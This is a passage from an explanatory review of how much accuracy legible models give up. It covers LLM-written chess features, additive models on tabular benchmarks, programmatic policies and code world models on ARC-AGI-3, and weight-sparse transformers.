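Poesia and Sampaio took positions from Lichess, an online chess site, and treated the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, as the correct answers. A model chooses a move by evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the one it rates best for the player. The last column of the table shows how often this matched Stockfish's choice. The error column shows the root-mean-square error in the estimated chance of winning, which ranges from 0 to 1.

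| Model | Training positions | Error | Engine's top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | None | – | 11.4% |
| Forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
| F2, GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.163 | 16.7% |
| D-ID3, GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
| F2, GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.169 | 31.4% |
| D-ID3, GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 50 million | 0.161 | 30.3% |
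| Same transformer design | 500 million | – | 58.5% |

The best legible model matched the engine's move 33.5% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a transformer trained on 250 times as many positions. With only 1,000 test positions, the 3-point lead could easily be due to chance, but even equal accuracy would be impressive with so much less training data.

The last row comes from Ruoss and colleagues (2024), who designed the transformer and trained it on ten times as much data. Its score rose by 28 points, or about 8.5 points per doubling of the data if the gains were even. The forests gained almost nothing from training on more than 200,000 positions. To reach 33.5% accuracy, the transformer would need roughly 65 million positions, over 300 times as many as the legible model. The legible model has not reached 58.5% with any amount of data tried so far. Ruoss and colleagues' strongest network,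 trained on 15 billion evaluated moves, reached 63.5% and a grandmaster-level rating against people online.

The gap opens because the forest's features stay fixed, while the network can use extra positions to learn distinctions it previously missed. Once LeaPR has its 1,000 functions, extra positions only help the forest set its thresholds and averages more precisely. Two positions with the same 1,000 values will get the same prediction, however different they look on the board. More data can't reduce the resulting approximation error.

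But the plateau depends on which model writes the features. With the same algorithm and the same 200,000 positions, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini raised D-ID3's move accuracy from 17.2% to 33.5%. Both models are far weaker than the best models of December 2026. A run with a current model and many more features might well level off at a higher accuracy, but no one seems to have published such a run.

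GPT-4o mini's features produced the lowest error in the table but poor moves, probably because choosing a move means ranking positions that differ by only one move. Most moves capture nothing and leave the material balance unchanged, so a model that relies heavily on material gives the resulting positions similar scores. It can still estimate the winning chances in unrelated positions well. A designer who looked only at average error would have picked the wrong model and concluded that legibility did not reduce capability.

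### Where the chess knowledge comes from

The figure of 200,000 positions does not include what GPT-5 mini had already learned about chess from its training text, such as the value of passed pawns, bishop pairs and control of the centre. The functions also call python-chess, a software library that contains the rules and can list the legal moves in a position or the pieces attacking a square. The transformer received each position as a line of text and had to learn from the evaluations alone how a knight moves.

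The forest trained on the same 200,000 positions, but with the raw board instead of the written features, scored 14.5%. The features therefore added 19 points, which is a rough estimate of how much this knowledge contributed. A fairer measure of how much capability is lost by requiring legibility would hold the features fixed and change only the model, as *SeqMaestro* does, but Poesia and Sampaio did not train a neural network on the same 1,000 features.

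LeaPR should therefore be most data-efficient in subjects that people have written about extensively. In a field with no literature and no software library, the language model would have to guess which features are useful from the examples in its prompt.

### Easy images and easy text

D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini produced the best LeaPR model on both of two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

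| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network (EfficientNetV2) | 98.8% | 90.9% |
| Best LeaPR model | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| Forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.3% |

The legible model is about 2 percentage points less accurate on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It makes more than two and a half times as many mistakes on MNIST and about a quarter more on Fashion-MNIST.

The comparison with the raw-pixel forest is more revealing. On Fashion-MNIST, up to 1,000 written features improved on it by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The other three LeaPR models did worse than raw pixels on both sets. These pictures are so small and simple that a method with no real features achieves most of the possible accuracy, so they are a poor test of whether features written in code can replace learned ones. Poesia and Sampaio describe the two benchmarks as little more than sanity checks.

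LeaPR was also at a disadvantage here because the language model never saw the images. D-ID3 gave the model only the classes that had ended up in a leaf, and the model had to propose features that might distinguish them. For a leaf containing both 5s and 8s, GPT-5 mini proposed counting the loose ends of the pen strokes, since an 8 is made of closed loops and has fewer than a 5. The resulting 30-line function made the best split.

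The gap almost disappears on text. When the task was to tell whether a person or a chatbot had written an essay, story or news article, LeaPR reached an F1 score of 98.8, against 99.0 for Ghostbuster, a detector whose developers also assembled the data set. The features may explain why the task was so easy. One of the most important measures the share of quotation marks that are curly. Texts by people tended to have either all curly marks or all straight ones, while chatbots often mixed them. Another measures how much of the text is in parentheses. A detector that relies on such habits could fail if someone pastes the text into a program that changes the quotation marks.

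Poesia and Sampaio found this out by ranking the features by influence and reading the top few, which they could not have done with a network. They did the same with a bird classifier that was right about every land bird pictured on land but only 84% of those pictured on water. For one of its mistakes, two of the three most influential features were explicitly about the presence of vegetation. Legible features make it possible to spot such shortcuts and the inflated benchmark scores that result from them.

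### Features that build on other features

The first limitation Poesia and Sampaio list is that every LeaPR feature is computed from the raw input and cannot use another feature's result. In a deep network, early layers typically detect edges, later layers combine edges into shapes, and still later layers combine shapes into objects. Poesia and Sampaio regard such hierarchies as the main advantage of deep networks, and expect LeaPR to need them before it can compete in more complex domains.

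Some of the consequences are visible in their chess code, where two of the ten functions in one list each include a separate routine for finding the king. Repeating a few lines is harmless, but a feature built on several levels of earlier ideas would have to repeat all of them, and the language model would have to write the whole feature correctly in one attempt.

The trees can combine features only clumsily, since each question compares one feature with one fixed number. Suppose one function counts White's available moves and another counts Black's. To determine who has more, a tree needs a series of questions, such as whether White has more than 20, whether Black has fewer than 20, and whether White has more than 25. If a function subtracts one count from the other, the tree needs only one question. The language model can write that function, but only by including the code for both counts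 again. A natural remedy would be a growing library like DreamCoder's, in which new functions can call old ones.

No published successor to LeaPR seems to have tried this yet. MICDE's *Learning Interpretable Models of Scientific Data* describes a University of Michigan project in which Poesia and other researchers plan to extend LeaPR to climate science, materials science and neuroscience. The related work from 2026 improves other parts of the method.

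*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents DEFT, a system that works much like D-ID3 but builds a single tree. To show why written features are needed, Huynh and colleagues use the task of detecting whether TATA occurs anywhere in a stretch of DNA. An ordinary tree can check only one position at a time, and TATA could start at any of 97 places in a sequence of 100 letters. In their test, such a tree grew deep enough to memorise the training sequences and still did poorly on new ones. A written feature can do the whole search in one line of Python. DEFT has the language model give a biological reason for each feature before writing the code, then revise the feature based on how well it splits the data. Huynh and colleagues want a biologist to be able to work through a prediction by hand in reasonable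 time, which would not be possible with LeaPR's 500 trees. They report that DEFT beats other tree-based methods and rivals black-box models, but its features also start from the raw sequence.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) replaces the forest with logistic regression, a simpler classifier that gives each yes-or-no feature one weight per class, so a reader can see at once what each feature contributes.

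For images, a neural network can supply the higher-level features. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (2026), the system learns programs from labelled pictures, using a vision-language model for perception. According to the workshop paper *Learning Visual Concepts via Vision Language Programs*, the network produces structured descriptions, which the system compiles into a symbolic program. As with Wang and colleagues' trees for Palworld creatures, the compromise is that people can read the rule but not the perception it relies on.

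### Tables with meaningful columns

Rudin's argument that legible models lose almost no accuracy is mostly about tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. Recent benchmarks make it possible to check this claim.

The strongest legible models in these comparisons are generalized additive models, which predict f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ), with one curve g for each column. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which builds these curves from decision trees and is widely used for medical data. EBMs can also include terms for pairs of columns.

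The main alternatives are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, and tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. Given a new table in which some rows are labelled, a tabular foundation model predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

TabArena, a public benchmark, compares all three on 51 real data tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full standings from the end of October 2026. The table below reports improvability, where lower is better. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines it as the percentage by which the best method's error on a data table is lower than the given method's, averaged over data tables.

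| Method | All 51 tables | 38 classification tables | 13 regression tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 16.7% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| EBM | 20.6% | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 33.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% |

The EBM is 20.6% worse than the best method in this sense, so its error is 1/(1 − 0.206) = 1.26 times the best method's. The same calculation gives 1.20 for CatBoost and 1.05 for Kumo-Tabular. The EBM's error is therefore about 5% higher than CatBoost's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's, though these figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

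Most of the classification tables use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If CatBoost had an AUC of 0.900 on such a table, a typical EBM would have about 0.896, a difference few users would notice, and the best foundation models would have about 0.915.

The EBM's results vary a good deal around these averages. TabArena also gives each method an Elo rating based on how often it beats the others. The EBM is rated 1,254 and CatBoost 1,400, which implies that the EBM should win on about 30% of tables. Kumo-Tabular is rated 1,957, so the EBM should beat it on fewer than 2%. The EBM also trails CatBoost by nearly twice as much in regression (about 7%) as in classification (about 4%).

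Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were the standard when she made it, but the best methods have since improved. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark in June 2025, the best method on each table beat CatBoost's error by an average of 7.6%. Sixteen months later, the average was 16.7%. If the EBM trailed CatBoost by as much then as it does now, its shortfall against the best method on each table has grown from about 12% to 21%. Some of that growth comes from more methods being entered, because the measure takes the best result on each table.

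### Does the gap grow with the size of the table?

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) is the largest collection of comparisons, reviewing 143 papers that cover 430 data sets. On average, it found no significant difference between additive models and neural networks on any of the three most common performance measures. The original researchers judged the network better on 27% of the data sets and the additive model better on 19%, and reached no clear verdict on most of the rest.

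In older studies that reported AUC, which model did better depended on the size of the data set. Before 2017, additive models did better on data sets of up to 350 rows. Networks did slightly better on those with 2,800 or more, but this advantage was no longer significant by 2015. For recent years, Doohan and colleagues found no link between size and which model did better. Results varied far more between papers than any recorded property of the data could explain, which suggests that the researchers' skill or preferences often determined the outcome.

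These findings seem to conflict with TabArena's, but the models used for comparison were different. Of the networks whose depth the papers reported, 70% had a single hidden layer. The median data set had 1,400 rows and 7 columns. Such networks were trained from scratch on each data set, as were the additive models.

A foundation model starts with what it learned from artificial tables, which helps most when the real table is small. Of TabArena's 51 tables, 29 have fewer than 10,000 rows. With an expected win rate above 98%, Kumo-Tabular must beat the EBM on nearly all of these too. Prior knowledge from pretraining favours the opaque model on tables, whereas it favoured the legible one in chess. One indication of how much this knowledge matters is that Cheng and colleagues raised their foundation model's regression rating by 228 points by improving only the artificial tables it was trained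 on. That gain corresponds to beating the earlier version on almost four tables in five.

Some of the EBM's 20% disadvantage may therefore come from a lack of prior knowledge rather than from the additive form. If so, a legible model could close that part of the gap by learning from a foundation model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* does part of this by using a foundation model to decide which combinations of columns an additive model should include. A direct test would be to have a foundation model label a very large number of extra rows and train an EBM on them. Any remaining gap would be mostly due to the EBM's form.

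Coding models can supply prior knowledge too. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) repeatedly show a coding model some labelled examples and ask it for the next rule in a set. The resulting rules match and often beat those of the best specialised rule learners on tabular data, especially when there is little training data, and beat them by large margins on text.

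*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 legible models on 216 tabular data sets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, outperformed the others fairly consistently. In classification, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a data set did not help predict which method would do best. Methods restricted to very small models, such as optimal sparse trees, took much longer to train.

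All these averages are for new cases that resemble the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) also tested cases that don't. Their additive model with pairwise terms ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on ordinary splits of another large benchmark, TALENT. They then compared it with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on new splits whose test rows differed systematically from the training rows, and found that the additive structure was an advantage.

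## Programs that choose actions or model an environment

A system that drives a car or plays a game acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A legible program can be a programmatic policy, a function π(s) = a that picks an action a in the situation s. It can instead be a world model in code, a function T(s, a) = s′ that predicts the situation s′ after the action. A world model needs a planner, a search procedure that tries out actions in the model before the system takes them.

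In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A policy might include the rule "if the box is left of its target and you are left of the box, move right". A world model would include the rule that walking into a box pushes it one square unless something blocks it. A planner would then try sequences of moves in the model until one puts every box in place. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a million ten-move sequences.

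A reader can tell from a policy what the system will do in a given case, but has to work out whether that action is sensible. The rules of a world model are easier to judge because the reader can check each one against the real environment, though finding out what the system will do requires running the planner. A world model also remains useful when the goal changes, whereas a policy usually has to change too. But a planner relies on many predictions in a row, so even small errors in the model can spoil a long plan.

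### Copying a network or searching directly

One way to find a policy is to train a neural network by trial and error and then fit a program to its choices. A simple copy tends to fail because one small mistake can lead the program into a situation that the network's examples don't cover. To address this, VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), runs the copy, looks up what the network would have done in the situations that arose, and fits a new decision tree to the enlarged data. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. In the Atari game Pong, the tree matched the network's perfect score, though it used positions and speeds as input instead of raw pixels.

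If no short program behaves much like the network, the program that copies it most closely may perform worse than one with a different strategy. Direct search avoids this problem by running candidate programs in the environment and keeping those that earn the most reward. In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024), Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis found that hill climbing, which makes small edits to a program and keeps the ones that help, did better than searching a neural encoding of programs.

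*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) reported an early example of a gap in reward between a program and a neural policy. In a car-racing simulator, the program drove more smoothly but more slowly, taking roughly 50% longer to complete a lap of the twisting Aalborg track. However, it could finish tracks it had not trained on, where the neural policy crashed. Several later papers also concluded that programs generalise better than neural networks.

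*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the experiments of four such papers and found that neural policies could generalise as well as the programs after simple changes to their training. One change was to use a smaller network and give it only the few measurements the program had received. Another was to reward caution, so that a car learned to drive slowly enough to get round an unfamiliar corner.

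This weakens a common argument for accepting a lower reward. It also suggests that the program's slow laps and its success on new tracks may partly share a cause. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need real algorithms, such as using a stack to track unfinished steps, and they want benchmarks to include more of these tasks. Until such tests are common, better generalisation is a plausible benefit of programmatic policies, but the older experiments don't establish it.

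### Writing rules and repairing them

WorldCoder, by Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), builds a world model while it acts. The system records every step it takes, and a language model writes a Python program that has to reproduce the whole record. When the program mispredicts a step, the language model receives that step and repairs the code. A planner then uses the program to search for actions, and carrying them out produces new steps to test the program on.

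WorldCoder requires a program to fit the record and also to predict that at least one plan would earn a reward. Without the second requirement, a program that predicts no reward for anything would fit perfectly until the system earned its first reward, and the planner would have no goal to pursue. If a plan fails in the real environment, the failure rules out the program that predicted its reward. The system therefore explores by trying plans that its current program predicts will succeed. In the grid worlds that Tang and colleagues tested, it needed far less experience than deep reinforcement learning.

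*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what a language model gains or loses by working through a program. A language model turned the written rules of board and card games, along with some sample play, into Python simulators, and a planner searched them for moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games. The result shows that a legible model's benefits can outweigh its drawbacks when it lets a planner search with little compute. It doesn't show that code is a better way to represent a game, because the planner added a lot of search.

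A single program becomes harder to write as the environment gets more complicated, because the language model has to get every rule right at once. Handling the parts separately makes the search far shorter, as in FlashFill. With 20 independent rules and a 1/2 chance of writing each one correctly, writing them separately takes about 40 attempts on average, compared with about a million for writing them all at once. Repairing a single large program reduces the number of attempts needed, but an edit that fixes one rule can break another.

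PoE-World (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses many small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of what happens next. It combines them by multiplying their probabilities:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × … × pₙ(next)^θₙ

The weight θ of each program reflects how much it helps to predict the recorded steps, and the system discards programs whose weight is close to zero. Suppose a ball moving right is touching a wall. One program gives it a 90% chance of continuing right and a 10% chance of going left, while a second, which deals with walls, gives 1% and 99%. If both weights are 1, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.009 for right and 0.099 for left, so the combined model predicts a bounce with about 92% probability. The first program can remain crude because the second corrects it near walls.

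Piriyakulkij and colleagues used this method to learn models of Pong and of Montezuma's Revenge, a much harder Atari game, from a small amount of recorded play. The Montezuma's Revenge model is thousands of lines long. Each small program is readable, but the model combines all of them to make a prediction, so a reader may need to look at many programs and their weights to understand a single prediction.

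### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is the largest test of these ideas so far. Earlier versions give worked examples of a rule, but in ARC-AGI-3 the system has to discover the rules by playing. The player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, with no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The benchmark has 135 games, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people playing them.

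The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it takes compared with first-time human players. A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. This standard is demanding, since OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

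ARC Prize has made 25 games public and holds back other sets for verified tests. The public games are easier. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private set.

At launch, the best models scored about half a percent on the semi-private set. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize found that models often noticed what an action did in one place but didn't infer a correct general rule from it. Some also completed an early level without learning anything they could use on the next. Requiring models to write a program seems a natural remedy, because the program has to contain a general rule and makes wrong predictions if that rule is wrong.

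In the Schema harness, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in July 2026, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's mechanism as a program, tests the program against the record of play, and uses it to plan. Schema scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

### Did the code cause the gain?

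The 82-point gap between Schema and the standard setup may not be due to programs alone, because Schema changed several things at once. Other researchers have since run the same model on the same 25 games in different harnesses.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Must write a simulator? | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | No | 13.3% |
| Same, with two memory settings changed | No | 38.3% |
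| Berman's coding environment | No | 73.7% |
| Rodionov's agent with a text model | No | 92.3% |
| Schema | Yes | 95.4% |
| Rodionov's agent with a tested program | Yes | 99.0% |

OpenAI's change was to the model's memory and did not involve code. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation. This change alone raised the score by 25 points, nearly tripling it, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

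Jeremy Berman gave models a computer and a log of the ARC-AGI-3 game so far, without telling them to write a parser, a simulator or a world model. According to *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% this way for $540 in total. It wrote 269 programs, including parsers that read the grid for all 25 games, search functions for 23 and working simulators for only 9. It finished 24 games, so it must have finished at least 15 without a working simulator.

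新智元 contrasts the 96.2% with an official score of 30.2% for the same model. Some of the 66-point difference arises because Berman used the easier public games, whereas ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified result. What the model chose to write is more informative than this comparison. Code was clearly useful for reading grids and trying out sequences of moves, but a full world model was often unnecessary.

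A rerun rule also raises the Schema score. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at a high reasoning setting, then reran every game that scored below 80 at the maximum setting and kept the higher of the two scores. Keeping the higher score would raise the average even if both runs used the same setting. Suppose a game scores 100 half the time and 40 the other half. A single run would average 70, but rerunning after a 40 and keeping the higher score would average 85.

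### Removing one requirement at a time

The most direct evidence comes from Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. Rodionov had built an earlier agent that combined all three features in the title, and wanted to know which of them mattered. The new study compares four versions of a simpler agent:

- The text version keeps a written description of how the game works.
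- The program version must also maintain a simulator and planning code.
- The simplified version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The tested version adds a fixed layout for the code and tools that replay every recorded action, reporting any cell where the simulator's grid differs from the real one.

The next table gives their scores on the public games. The last column is the tested version's price-weighted token use divided by the text version's.

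| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Tested | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 | 3.4 |

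Requiring only that the rules be written as a program lowered the score in three of four cases, and the average change across all four was a drop of just under 2 points. Adding simplification and testing produced the best score in every case, between 2 and 13 points above the text version. The benefit therefore seems to come less from writing the rules as code than from being able to check the code exactly against the record. Using a stronger model raised the score by more than any of these requirements did.

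The small differences are unreliable because each version played each game only once. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the tested version got stuck on one game and scored 4.8, while the text version scored 90.6. That game alone moved the average over 25 games by 3.4 points, more than the gap between several of the versions.

Requiring a tested program did not lower scores in these experiments and probably raised them, but it used many more tokens. With GPT-5.5, the text version at extra high effort outscored the tested version at high effort, 72.5 to 65.6, while using a third as many tokens. A designer with a fixed token budget would have done better to use it for more reasoning than for a tested simulator. Sol, a stronger model, gained less from the requirement because its text version also completed all 183 levels at maximum effort. Its tested version still used about three times as many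 tokens.

Other teams have moved away from requiring a simulator. The developers of the agent toolkit Strands Agents scored 99.95% with Opus 5, which kept the history in an external log, retrieved only the relevant parts and wrote 734 scripts. They cite research in which agents with this kind of log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar harness, at comparable scores. NVIDIA also had its agent interact with the games directly, to test a general-purpose agent without a world-model layer made for ARC.

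None of these experiments restricts the system as tightly as a strict legibility requirement would. All of Rodionov's versions could run Python, and even the tested version could take an action that its program had not recommended. A person reading the simulator would learn what the agent had written down about the game, but couldn't be sure that the agent used it to choose its moves.

### Readable notes and opaque memory

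By September 2026, a model could nearly complete the benchmark without such a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. ARC Prize also says the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It developed something like a world model without being told to write one in code. People may be able to read such rules, but they can't run them to check their predictions, as they could with a Python simulator.

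The two harnesses differ in how they preserve information, which affects legibility. In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests in an opaque form and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
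| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

At maximum effort, replacing opaque memory with notes lowered the score by 36 points and raised the cost by half. At medium effort, it lowered the score by 60 points. These results may be a better guide than the Schema result to how much capability legibility sacrifices, since a designer who wants to follow an agent's thinking would want everything it remembers to be readable. But compaction accounts for some of the difference, and training may too, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained. A model trained to rely on written notes might lose much less.

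The December results fit that possibility. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% with a provider adapter, but scored 70.3% in the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard harness with 81.2%, so at least one model could do well with notes alone. Tufa Labs won the separate contest for offline systems with 72.56%. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts providers using different settings as long as they clearly report the settings and the cost.

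### An experiment that would isolate code

Rodionov's design leaves the effect of code mixed with the effect of testing, because only the version with a program received the replay tools. A text model could also be tested. The agent could write down what it expects each object to do before every action, and the harness could report each wrong prediction. One model, with the same memory and the same token budget throughout, would then play under five conditions:

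- text notes, with no code and no testing
- text notes, with predictions tested against the game
- a simulator in code, with no testing
- a simulator in code, tested against the record
- a tested simulator, with every action chosen by a planner that uses only the simulator

The first four would separate the effect of code from the effect of testing, and would show whether each helps more when the other is present. The fifth would measure the effect of the full restriction, because the agent could act only on what it had put into the program. Comparing the fifth with the fourth would show how much the agent knows but can't write down.

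The games would have to be new, because GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games and may have been trained on them. Every condition would need the same rule on reruns, preferably that none are allowed. Each condition would also have to be run at several token budgets, because the tested program's advantage at equal effort can disappear at equal cost.

Detecting a small effect would take many runs. If a game's score has a standard deviation of 25 points from one run to the next, a comparison based on one run of 25 games per condition has a standard error of about 7 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition would need about 44 runs of every game. Berman paid $540 for one run of the public games. At that price, each condition would cost about $24,000 and the whole experiment $120,000.

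## Neural networks constrained to be readable

The systems described so far replace a neural network with a program, a tree or a list of features, or pair it with one. Researchers can also keep the network and constrain it until people can follow how it works by reading a wiring diagram instead of code.

Current language models are transformers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, whose positions are called channels. Every layer reads from these channels and adds its results back to them. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while neurons combine the numbers at a single token. The weights set how strongly each head or neuron reads from or writes to each channel.

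In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. If there are 2,048 channels, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so explaining what makes it respond means considering thousands of small influences. Most neurons also respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A small network isn't necessarily readable either. Some of the tiny networks in a collection called AlgZoo remain unexplained.

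### Setting almost every weight to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

After each training step, the OpenAI researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, from all of them at the start to the target number halfway through training. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later update made it one of the largest. They also limited activity so that only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network could be nonzero.

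Even a sparse network contains far more than any single behaviour needs. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task. They gave each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel) an on-off switch, then trained the switches so that the network did the task well with as few nodes on as possible. A switched-off node stays at its average value, so it carries no information about the current text. The nodes left on form a circuit, whose size the researchers measured by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect the nodes. They normally required each circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

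### How the network closes a quotation mark

A string in Python can start with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The network's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps.

In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron indicates which kind it is, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.

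An attention head in a later layer then brings this information forward. Attention heads compare a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and copy a "value" from the tokens that match best. Here, the query is nearly constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark. The value comes from the second neuron, and the network outputs a double mark if it is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

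This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two central neurons and two central attention channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that people could trace such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about harder tasks. Their circuit for counting nested brackets uses 6 channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, even after they set aside parts with another 1,217. They needed about a day of work to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

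The bracket circuit also shows how reading a network can reveal a fault. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the full network did close long nested lists incorrectly. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

### What the extra compute pays for

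At equal loss on the training task, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense ones. But Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. They attribute this to hardware and to the training method but don't say how much each contributes, though a rough estimate is possible from their technical details.

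Most of the arithmetic in a sparse model is multiplication by zero, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, zeros included. Suppose a sparse model with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero uses 1,000 times as much compute per token as an equally capable dense model. Both then do about the same number of useful multiplications, meaning those by nonzero weights, and the zeros account for all the extra compute. If the sparse model uses only 100 times as much compute, it does a tenth as many useful multiplications as the dense one. With 1 in 100 weights nonzero and 1,000 times the compute, it does ten times as many. The constraint may therefore require little or no extra useful arithmetic, depending on which sparsity goes with which compute multiplier.

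Skipping the zeros saves time only when very few weights are nonzero. On an Nvidia H100 processor, the units that multiply solid blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units that can skip zeros can do about 60 trillion. In theory, skipping should be faster once fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below about 1%. If the time below that point falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a model with 1 in 1,000 nonzero would run about ten times faster than it would without skipping, which would reduce a multiplier of 100 to 1,000 to between 10 and 100.

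Training would gain less. Each step needs three large multiplications of similar size for every weight matrix, and the one that calculates how to change the weights involves no sparse matrix. Even if the other two took no time, training would be at most three times faster unless someone found a shortcut for the third. Gao and colleagues consider this and the other training problems tractable, but they argue that even specially designed chips could never make sparse models as efficient as dense ones, because connecting any input to any output takes extra space on the chip.

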